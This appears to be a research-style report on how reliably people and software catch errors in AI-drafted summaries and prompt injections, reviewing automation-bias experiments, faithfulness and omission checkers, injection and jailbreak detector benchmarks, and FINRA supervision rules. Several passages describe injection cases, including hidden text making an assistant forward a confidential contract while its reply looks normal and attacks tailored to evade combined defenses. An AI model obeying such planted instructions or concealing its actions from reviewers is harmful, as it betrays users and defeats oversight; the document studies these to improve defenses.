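Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% left each error in, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An employer therefore can't treat a record of edits as proof that someone checked the facts.

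The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. In real use, clinicians seem to reject many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports on 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients, with 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the rest. A few kinds of subtle error were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest increase, 1.1 percentage points, was in failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. That is one or two of the 132 drafts and could be chance.

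### How readily people adopt a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. A standard example asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

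| First experiment (359 people) | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The gap between the last two rows has a Cohen's h of 0.81, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Participants opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

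In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered people's accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), but hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed it most of the time. They also did better than the others on a puzzle without the chatbot (64% against 42%), so wrong advice left them 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the others. The unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person. Because the same participants got both the payment and the feedback,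 the experiment can't show which one helped.

The 80% figure is not an estimate of how often office staff accept a false summary. Someone checking the Halden summary can open the thread, whereas the puzzles had no source to consult. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach on their own.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists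 and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The review calls it plausible that fluent writing makes the bias stronger, but found no direct test of this. The radiologists saw a suggested category instead of a persuasive paragraph, so the bias can be strong without fluent text.

Reviewers may also relax because most outputs are fine. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes a trial of AI scribes, which write notes from recorded medical visits. In that trial, 94.7% of the notes had no serious error, and clinicians signed nearly 15% without editing them. If they were as likely to leave a seriously faulty note unedited as any other, about 8 notes in 1,000 went into the record unedited with a serious error.

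Biro and colleagues suggested that the many correct drafts had lowered the doctors' vigilance. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the number of errors. If they are right, office workers may miss a larger share of errors than the doctors did, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty and most office AI assistants presumably produce faulty drafts less often.

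*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions should be especially hard to catch without rereading the source, but these were easier to notice than omissions in meeting minutes would be. The doctors had each patient's message in front of them, and they should have known to give the missing advice. An accounts clerk has no such knowledge to suggest that Tomas had objected to the Halden payment.

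People who know the source can find many omissions. In a ten-week hospital trial that TechTarget reports, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI summaries of hospital stays. They flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

People who read only a summary may make decisions without knowing what it left out. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a study of 70 people who read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. The summaries could omit a reviewer's complaints. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

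### Source passages, links and explanations

Giving reviewers part of the source can help them check faster. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about science articles. The researchers had altered about 30% of the answers to make them wrong. One group could read the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation by another AI.

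| What the reviewer saw | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught (recall) | Correct answers rejected (false positive rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81% to 86%, because people with the explanation made up for the errors they missed by accepting nearly every correct answer. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that explanations had roughly halved recall.

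The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers instructed the second AI to justify each answer but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might help more.

The three paragraphs would be less useful for catching omissions. Software selected them by matching words in the AI's answer, and a summary that leaves out Tomas's objection contains few words that would match the passage where he raised it. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, but the difference between them and the group with three paragraphs was not statistically significant.

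Professionals can also benefit from citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

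The sources were a useful signal, since the AI was right 93% of the time when reviewers found support for its answer and 66% when they didn't. They also made its mistakes persuasive. When the AI was wrong and physicians had initially been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers appeared to have support, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

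Similarly, the injected bank account in the Halden example links to a real email, which could make a reviewer more confident in the false summary.

Chanda and colleagues made their physicians assess every source, which people at work may not do. Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who received an AI summary with live web links were not motivated to explore the sources. Participants in a study that Columbia Journalism Review describes scanned AI answers for the names of news outlets they trusted, as a shortcut to judging credibility. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Clinicians who open the link can quickly check whether a fact was invented.

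### Reading first, marked uncertainty and training

Reviewers who read the source before the AI's version may be harder to mislead. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that stated planted errors and defended them when challenged. One task was to summarize a 700-word article in 15 minutes. The researchers recorded mouse and keyboard activity and found that people who began with focused reading tended to keep fewer of the errors. Conscientious people may both read more and check more, so this doesn't prove that telling everyone to read first would work.

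In another task, some people hesitated over the chatbot's answer and questioned it, but accepted it anyway. Reading the original thread is a much better check than asking the assistant whether it is sure.

Reading first also uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save. AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. An employee who has to read a long thread before approving a two-line reply saves little time by having the assistant draft it.

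Marking doubtful outputs has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light color for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different models. Blinded graders scored that group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

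The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. A traffic light also depends on the models behind it. If they fail to detect a wrong payment date, a reviewer could accept the date because of the green light, just as they might because of a misleading citation.

Some evidence also supports cautious wording. Irons and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's trust in an AI and made them more accurate. But Liu and colleagues note that models are often poor at judging their own uncertainty. They also warn that forcing users to stop and think takes effort and can lead them to reject good answers.

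People who have had AI training can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult flawed ChatGPT suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

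### Planted errors as a measure of reviewers

An employer can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to some summaries and counting how many they find. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also report 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, reviewers catch about 60% of them, so the summaries contained about 50 real errors and reviewers missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true share could be from about 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about 37 and 83.

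The results of these experiments depend heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. An employer who planted only false names and dates would not learn whether its staff notice when an objection has been left out.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because an employer can immediately tell people which ones they missed. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some reason to expect this, but its participants were paid for accuracy and got feedback after every answer, whereas an office could give feedback only on items whose correct answers it already knew.

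### Compared with working unaided

People also write poor notes, forget objections and misread dates without AI. Biro's experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it shows that review is a weak safeguard, but not that patients would have received better advice without the drafts. A tired doctor writing without a draft might also have mistaken the child's emergency for a stomach bug.

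In experiments that also test people working without AI, those who have its help often do better on average. Chanda's physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned 23 right ones. Even Shaw and Nave's results favor the chatbot overall. At the rates in their first experiment, a chatbot would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before access to it lowered people's average score. The threshold is that high because people working alone got fewer than half of the puzzles right. It would be much lower for Priya, who was at the meeting and knows what Marta decided.

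The evidence on written summaries is less favorable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays, and reviewers judged the two kinds similar in overall quality. The AI's summaries contained more errors, and the extra ones were mainly omissions and inaccuracies. The AI's summaries also scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7, though both scores are low. Healthcare Innovation reports that physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the entries counted as physicians' errors may have been true, because a physician can know things about a patient that nobody had written down.

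The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, using recordings of the same staged visits, and found that the AI notes were consistently lower in quality, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*.

Both studies compared unedited AI text with human writing, but the usual advice is to have a person edit the AI's draft. To test this in an office, researchers could randomly assign employees either to summarize a thread themselves or to correct an assistant's summary, then have graders who don't know which is which compare the results with the thread. They should also record how long each group takes and how serious its errors are, because an assistant could reduce the number of errors and still leave the firm worse off, for example by preventing ten misspelled names but causing one payment to a thief.

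### When the reply looks normal

All of these experiments put the error in the text that people reviewed, but a prompt injection may leave no error there. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) defines a covert success as an injection that works without leaving a visible trace in the assistant's final reply. Whether an attack stays covert depends on whether the assistant returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's instruction. The researchers deliberately produced this outcome in all four models they tested.

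Suppose Priya asks for a summary of the Halden thread, and hidden text makes the assistant forward a confidential contract to a thief before writing it. The summary could still report the payment date, the reason and Tomas's objection correctly. Priya could check every sentence against the thread and find nothing wrong, because the harm came from forwarding the contract, not from the summary.

The tests covered only single requests, and a user might notice something odd in a longer conversation. A model also judged which replies showed traces of an attack, although human reviewers largely agreed with it. With or without these limits, someone reviewing a reply sees only what the assistant included in it. They would have to examine the record of the assistant's actions to detect the theft of the contract. That record could still miss a zero-click attack like EchoLeak, in which the app sent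 the data out while loading an image, so an investigator would also need a record of the app's outgoing requests.

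## Tests of automatic detectors

Software can check every incoming email and every summary, which employees rarely have time to do. Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

### How the detectors work

An injection detector looks for instructions in untrusted content. It is usually a small language model, trained on examples of clean and poisoned text, that scores each email or file before the assistant reads it. Other detectors monitor the assistant's behavior. Task Shield, one of 13 defenses that Chen, Li and colleagues tested in *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (2026), compares each action the assistant proposes with the user's request. If Priya asked for a summary and the assistant tries to email a contract to a stranger, the mismatch reveals the attack, however the planted text was worded. This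 check would not catch a false payment date in a summary, because that error involves no such action.

A jailbreak detector reads what the user types and estimates whether it is an attempt to get around the assistant's rules.

A faithfulness checker compares a finished summary with its source. It typically splits the summary into short claims and tests each one. The inaccurate Halden summary would give about five:

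- The payment is €48,000.
- It moved from 12 to 26 March.
- The reason is that quality needs to finish checking the batch.
- The team agreed to the change.
- Priya will tell Halden today.

The transcript supports all of these except the fourth, because Marta made the decision and Tomas objected. Some checkers test the claims with an entailment model, a small model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. Others use an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to compare each claim with the source. Judges usually cost more to run. In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which respond to a yes-or-no question with only a probability.

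### How many unsupported statements checkers catch

The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 sets of statements that people have checked against a document. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, defines the task as checking whether the document logically supports the statement. It scores detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported statements accepted and the share of unsupported statements caught, so guessing would score 50%.

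Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a score of 79.5% for the checker their company sells, which ties with the best result on the leaderboard in mid-November. The checker has models from different providers assess each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson also tested two of those models individually, both commercial decision models. The table shows the results for 772 statements from meeting summaries, 150 of them unsupported.

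| Checker | Unsupported statements caught (recall) | Supported statements flagged (false positive rate) | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GauntletScore | 72.7% | 11.9% | 80.4% |
| Model A alone | 64.7% | 2.7% | 81.0% |
| Model B alone | 60.7% | 2.7% | 79.0% |

GauntletScore caught 109 of the unsupported statements and raised 74 false alarms, while Model A caught 97 and raised 17. GauntletScore thus found 12 more errors but flagged 57 more correct statements, a difference that barely shows in balanced accuracy. False alarms matter more where errors are rarer. In an office where 2% of statements are wrong, Model A would catch about 13 errors and raise about 26 false alarms per 1,000 statements, while GauntletScore would catch about 15 and raise about 117.

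A frontier model shows a similar trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 statements from the same benchmark to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a decision model that costs 187 times less to run. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. But Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported statements as supported, while Jev passed 23.2%. The published figures imply that Astra also wrongly rejected about 38% of the supported statements, against 30% for Jev. Astra is the better choice if a missed error would do serious harm and someone has time to check the extra false alarms.

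Splitting a summary into claims can isolate one wrong detail. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 news summaries that Model A got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary sentence by sentence. But it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that set, and it rejected many fair paraphrases of Wikipedia sources. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found that GPT-4o did slightly better when it judged whole summaries, although the instructions also differed. Splitting doesn't always help, perhaps because a claim can lose its context when it is separated from the sentences around it.

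Detectors score much lower on difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) chose articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about, and found that detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. Tamber and colleagues retested detectors on the clearer cases in this set, and the best ordinary LLM judge reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%.

They then gave the judge nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had already marked the errors. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84%, and it caught 81% of the faulty summaries while flagging 13% of the sound ones. This method is useful for a leaderboard that reuses its articles, but an office summarizes each email thread once, so it would have no marked summaries of that thread to give the judge.

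### Agreement with people

All these figures are measured against human labels, which can be wrong. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 1,835 news summaries. The models matched the original labels on 86–89% of them. Two people then reviewed 141 of the disputed cases. The reviewers sided with the models in 70 of the 84 cases where both models disagreed with the label.

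This suggests the models were more accurate than the first figures indicated. However, the reviewers saw each model's written reasons but none for the original label, which may have swayed them.

How well an LLM judge agrees with human annotators also depends on the question. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared an LLM judge with two human annotators on meeting minutes. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other on whether the minutes contained a given fact. It did worse on whether the transcript supported a statement in the minutes. One likely reason is that the second question requires searching a long transcript rather than reading only the minutes.

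Accuracy also depends on which model is the judge. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from summaries. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some judges consistently flag too many errors and others too few.

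Automatic judges are sometimes more accurate than human annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge based on GPT-4o and the majority vote of ordinary annotators with an expert auditor on 522 customer-support cases. The judge was closer to the auditor on almost every measure. An employer could therefore use a judge for routine checks and have an expert audit a sample of its verdicts.

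### Finding what a summary left out

A checker that starts from the claims in a summary can't detect an objection that the summary leaves out, so an omission detector has to start from the source. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One extracts statements, keeps the relevant ones, maps how they relate and looks for gaps in the map. The other asks a language model directly what is missing.

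Language models have been poor at noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify material removed from a document, and they did worse when less was missing. A detector checking a summary also has to judge which omissions matter.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid that judgment by naming the important fact in advance. They then change this fact in the source and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model gives the summary. Suppose Tomas's warning concerned the June delivery instead of the April one. A summary that mentions April should become much less likely, while the probability of one that never mentions the warning should hardly change.

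They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained the chosen fact and the other did not. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty item higher than a randomly chosen sound one; guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.76–0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method they tried. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the likelihood. After they adjusted for this, a simpler version of the method fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62, which means much of its success came from matching words rather than meaning.

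In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a detector to identify important facts by learning from old hospital summaries which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include. The detector flags such sentences when an AI summary omits them. In a review of 25 hospital stays, clinicians confirmed that it had found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system built from language models. An omission counted if either of two clinicians confirmed it. These counts don't measure the detector's recall, which would require a full list of what the summaries left out.

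A company could train a similar detector on its past minutes. If those minutes recorded decisions but left out objections, the detector would learn to treat objections as unimportant.

### Semantic entropy and what followed

Some methods look for hallucinations without comparing the output with a source. The best known is semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

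entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all give 26 March as the payment date, the entropy is zero. If five say 12 March and five say 26 March, it is about 0.69, and ten different dates would give 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested the method on summaries of invented financial texts. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all the sampled summaries fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4 the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Long summaries of the same text probably look alike to the grouping program even when a figure differs. Semantic entropy would also be poor at detecting a prompt injection that made the assistant give the same false date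 every time.

Later methods measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. One scored 0.75 on the same financial summaries with GPT-5.4 but 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini. Pawar and colleagues also tried combining agreement between answers with the model's confidence in each word, and found that no method was best in every case.

Other researchers used probes, small programs that look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes first reduced the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy and were later adapted to long texts.

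Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, give good reason to distrust many published detector scores. They found that researchers had built popular benchmarks in a way that let a simple program get near-perfect results just by comparing texts. They tested 22 methods under stricter conditions, and most did little better than guessing. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on labelled examples. Such probes use the model's internal activity, which an employer that uses Copilot can't see, so only a supplier with access to it could run one. The employer can at least check a summary against its source.

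### Independent tests of injection detectors

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors and two LLM judges on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the records an AI agent reads while doing tasks such as managing a calendar or handling a store's orders. The table shows recall for four of the detectors, with each detector's threshold set separately for each benchmark to give a 1% false positive rate.

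| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score could have almost no protection for an agent like AgentDojo's. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included more than 1,000 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in this test. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembled an agent's records, and it led on both agent benchmarks. The two LLM judges caught 54–78% of the attacks on those benchmarks.

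False alarms varied just as much. At their standard settings, some detectors flagged none of the harmless records and others flagged most of them. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that only confirmed a password update. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless records. Because each task involves reading several records, this would have interrupted 69% of the tasks.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar weakness in a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 on the usual test. F1 combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. The detector still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts about security. Shire and Kim chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in an ordinary inbox should be lower, but it may be higher in a company's IT department, where people often write about security.

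These tests used fixed attacks. An attacker who knew the detector could adapt to it, so Liu treats the recall figures as upper limits.

### Independent evidence on jailbreak detectors is thin

Most of the recent results for jailbreak detectors come from their developers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its detector caught 96% of the jailbreaks in a collection it had not trained on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports 81% on a different collection, or 78% after its developers removed a category that overlapped with the training data. These results don't show which detector is better, because the prompts were different.

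*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its detection rate held up when another model reworded the jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but the developers chose the attacks, and an outsider might find more effective ones.

Measuring how many jailbreaks succeed when no detector stops them is also hard. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight methods of judging whether a jailbreak had succeeded, using the same data for each. One method recognized 85% of the successful jailbreaks and another only 26%. A company using the latter would seriously underestimate how often its staff got past the rules.

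### When defenses get in each other's way

Companies often combine several defenses against injection. Chen and colleagues tested 65 single and combined defenses on an agent that handled banking, travel, office files and Slack messages. They first used standard attacks, then wrote new ones to target three of the combinations.

| Defenses | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate, standard attacks | Attack success rate, tailored attacks |
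| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14–44% |
| Marking outside text and limiting the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Checking actions and cleaning retrieved text | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Four defenses together | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

Each rate in the last column comes from 100 attempts, so the differences between the three combinations could be due to chance. The range in the top row comes from repeating the same tailored attacks with the defenses off. The defenses still helped, but the near-zero rates against standard attacks made them look more effective than they were.

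The four-defense combination blocked every standard attack, mainly because the agent could hardly do anything. It completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to conflicts between defenses that worked on their own. For example, one defense could remove information that another needed to approve an action. Preserving some of that information raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, and still no standard attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues turned such repairs into general rules, which an AI coding agent used to fix six other combinations. The completion rate for harmless tasks rose from 85.4% to 100%.

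A company that adds a defense should therefore test the whole combination on ordinary work, as well as on attacks written for that combination.

### One million emails

Malicious emails are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, 100 of which carry an injection, and its detector catches 65% of them. A 65% detection rate is realistic, since the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% and 69% of the attacks in AgentDojo, and the text classifiers in *LLMail-Inject* caught 60–68% in the first phase.

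| False positive rate | Real attacks flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 65 | about 50,000 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 65 | about 10,000 | 0.65% |
| 0.1% | 65 | about 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.0065% | 65 | about 65 | 50% |

At one minute per alert, staff would need about 834 hours to review the alerts in the first row and 18 hours for the third. In every row, 35 malicious emails get through. A stricter threshold would normally let more through, so reducing false alarms while keeping recall at 65% requires a better detector.

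The company could block flagged emails automatically instead of reviewing them. At a 5% false positive rate, this would keep about 50,000 harmless emails from its assistants. If Ivo's invoice were among them, Priya's summary would be inaccurate because it would leave the invoice out.

The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 0.1% of 7,504 harmless passages from business emails, web pages and software documentation, but 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless records. The higher rate would mean about 6,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Because the rate varies with the text, a company needs to measure it on a large sample of its own email. A detector that flagged none of 300 harmless emails could still have a true false positive rate of about 1%.

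### What vendors have published

Theta Lake's supervision software inspects what workplace assistants write and what employees ask them. *AI Content Inspection for Zoom AI Companion & Microsoft Copilot* says the software can detect exposed confidential data and risky user behavior, and can assess AI interactions for "accuracy and completeness", but gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these tasks. The completeness claim most needs evidence, because researchers' omission detectors perform poorly.

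In May 2026 the company added a detector for prompt injection to its existing one for jailbreaks, according to *Your Employees Are Not the Only AI Risk* (Law, 2026). The article contains no test results either. It mentions two certifications, but these concern how the company manages AI risks such as bias and data privacy, not how many attacks the software catches.

Some other suppliers' detectors have public results:

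| Detector | What it checks | Public test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GauntletScore | Whether a source supports a statement | The company released its verdict on every test statement, but not its code |
| Vectara's open detector | Whether a summary contains hallucinations | Tamber and colleagues, some of them from Vectara, report a balanced accuracy of 61–69% on meeting summaries |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Injections and jailbreaks | Liu tested it independently on injections |
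| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | Injections | The *LLMail-Inject* researchers, who included it in their contest, published its recall |
| ProtectAI v2 | Injections | Its maker's figures come from private data, but Liu tested it independently |

Liu's comparison left out commercial detectors available only as online services. Public results for downloadable detectors are therefore weak evidence about the products an employer is most likely to buy.

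Theta Lake's update also includes a detector for "unethical summary steering", which looks for users who tell an assistant to leave a topic out of a summary. It might catch Marta if she asked the assistant to omit Tomas's objection, but if the assistant left it out without being asked, there would be no request to find.

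## Rules, records and the design of review

People and software both miss errors, so an employer has to decide which AI-written messages need review, who should review them, and what records to keep. Most employers can decide this for themselves, but US brokerage firms are required to supervise what their staff write and to keep copies.

### What a brokerage firm must do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, regulates these firms alongside the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that the SEC oversees.

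Suppose a broker named Dana has an AI assistant summarize her phone call with a customer, then emails him the summary. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires her firm to have written procedures for reviewing correspondence and internal messages about its securities business. A registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise brokers, must conduct the review and document it in writing. The rule makes no exception for text that software drafted, and final responsibility stays with the firm.

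A principal doesn't have to read every email before it goes out. *FINRA Rule 3110.06*, a summary by the archiving software vendor Smarsh, states that a firm that lets some correspondence go unreviewed must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow the procedures. Dana's firm could therefore review a sample of her emails after they go out.

Her own check of the draft would not count as this review, even if she were a principal, because Rule 3110 bars supervisors from supervising their own activities. The rule has an exception for firms that document why their size makes compliance impossible.

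The requirements change if Dana sends the same text to many people. Quest CE explains that FINRA's Rule 2210 generally treats a written message as a "retail communication" once it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and that a principal must approve most of these before use. If Dana sends an assistant's summary of a fund's prospectus to 25 customers, her firm can review it afterward, but if she sends it to 26 within 30 days, a principal normally has to approve it first.

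Rule 2210 also forbids leaving out a material fact if that would make a message misleading. A summary that gave the fund's returns but left out its limit on withdrawals could break the rule even if every sentence in it were true. Current detectors are worst at finding this kind of error.

FINRA's Rule 4511 and the SEC's Rule 17a-4 set recordkeeping requirements. Under Rule 17a-4, firms must keep communications relating to their "business as such" for at least three years. *Control 3.2*, part of an unofficial guide to Copilot for financial firms, includes Copilot chat history in this category. That reading is cautious, because Dana's email to her customer is plainly a communication, but it is debatable whether her exchange with the software that drafted it is one too.

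### What FINRA only suggests

FINRA released its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025, with a much longer discussion of generative AI than the year before, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report creates no new rules, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* points out, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) reads it as a key signal of what FINRA will focus on when it examines firms.

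FINRA's *GenAI*, the relevant part of the report, names "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the most common use. It defines this as condensing large volumes of text and pulling out specific items, relationships or key information. It then lists measures that firms "may want to consider":

- storing logs of prompts and outputs, for accountability and troubleshooting;
- tracking which version of a model they used and when;
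- having people review the model's outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias;
- testing accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy.

Rule 3110 requires Dana's firm to have a procedure for reviewing her correspondence, while keeping prompt logs is only a suggestion. In practice the difference is smaller, because the rule requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance and doesn't specify what is reasonable for AI. An examiner could fairly ask how a firm that has never tested its assistant knows that its reviews are adequate.

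Tracking versions is the easiest of these measures to justify. Error rates differ widely between models, and a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the product's name. A firm that knows the date of the change can compare errors before and after it.

FINRA's advice on human review is much vaguer. It doesn't suggest what share of outputs to review or how many errors a reviewer should catch. A firm could follow it fully and still have reviewers who miss most serious errors, as most of the doctors in Biro's experiment did.

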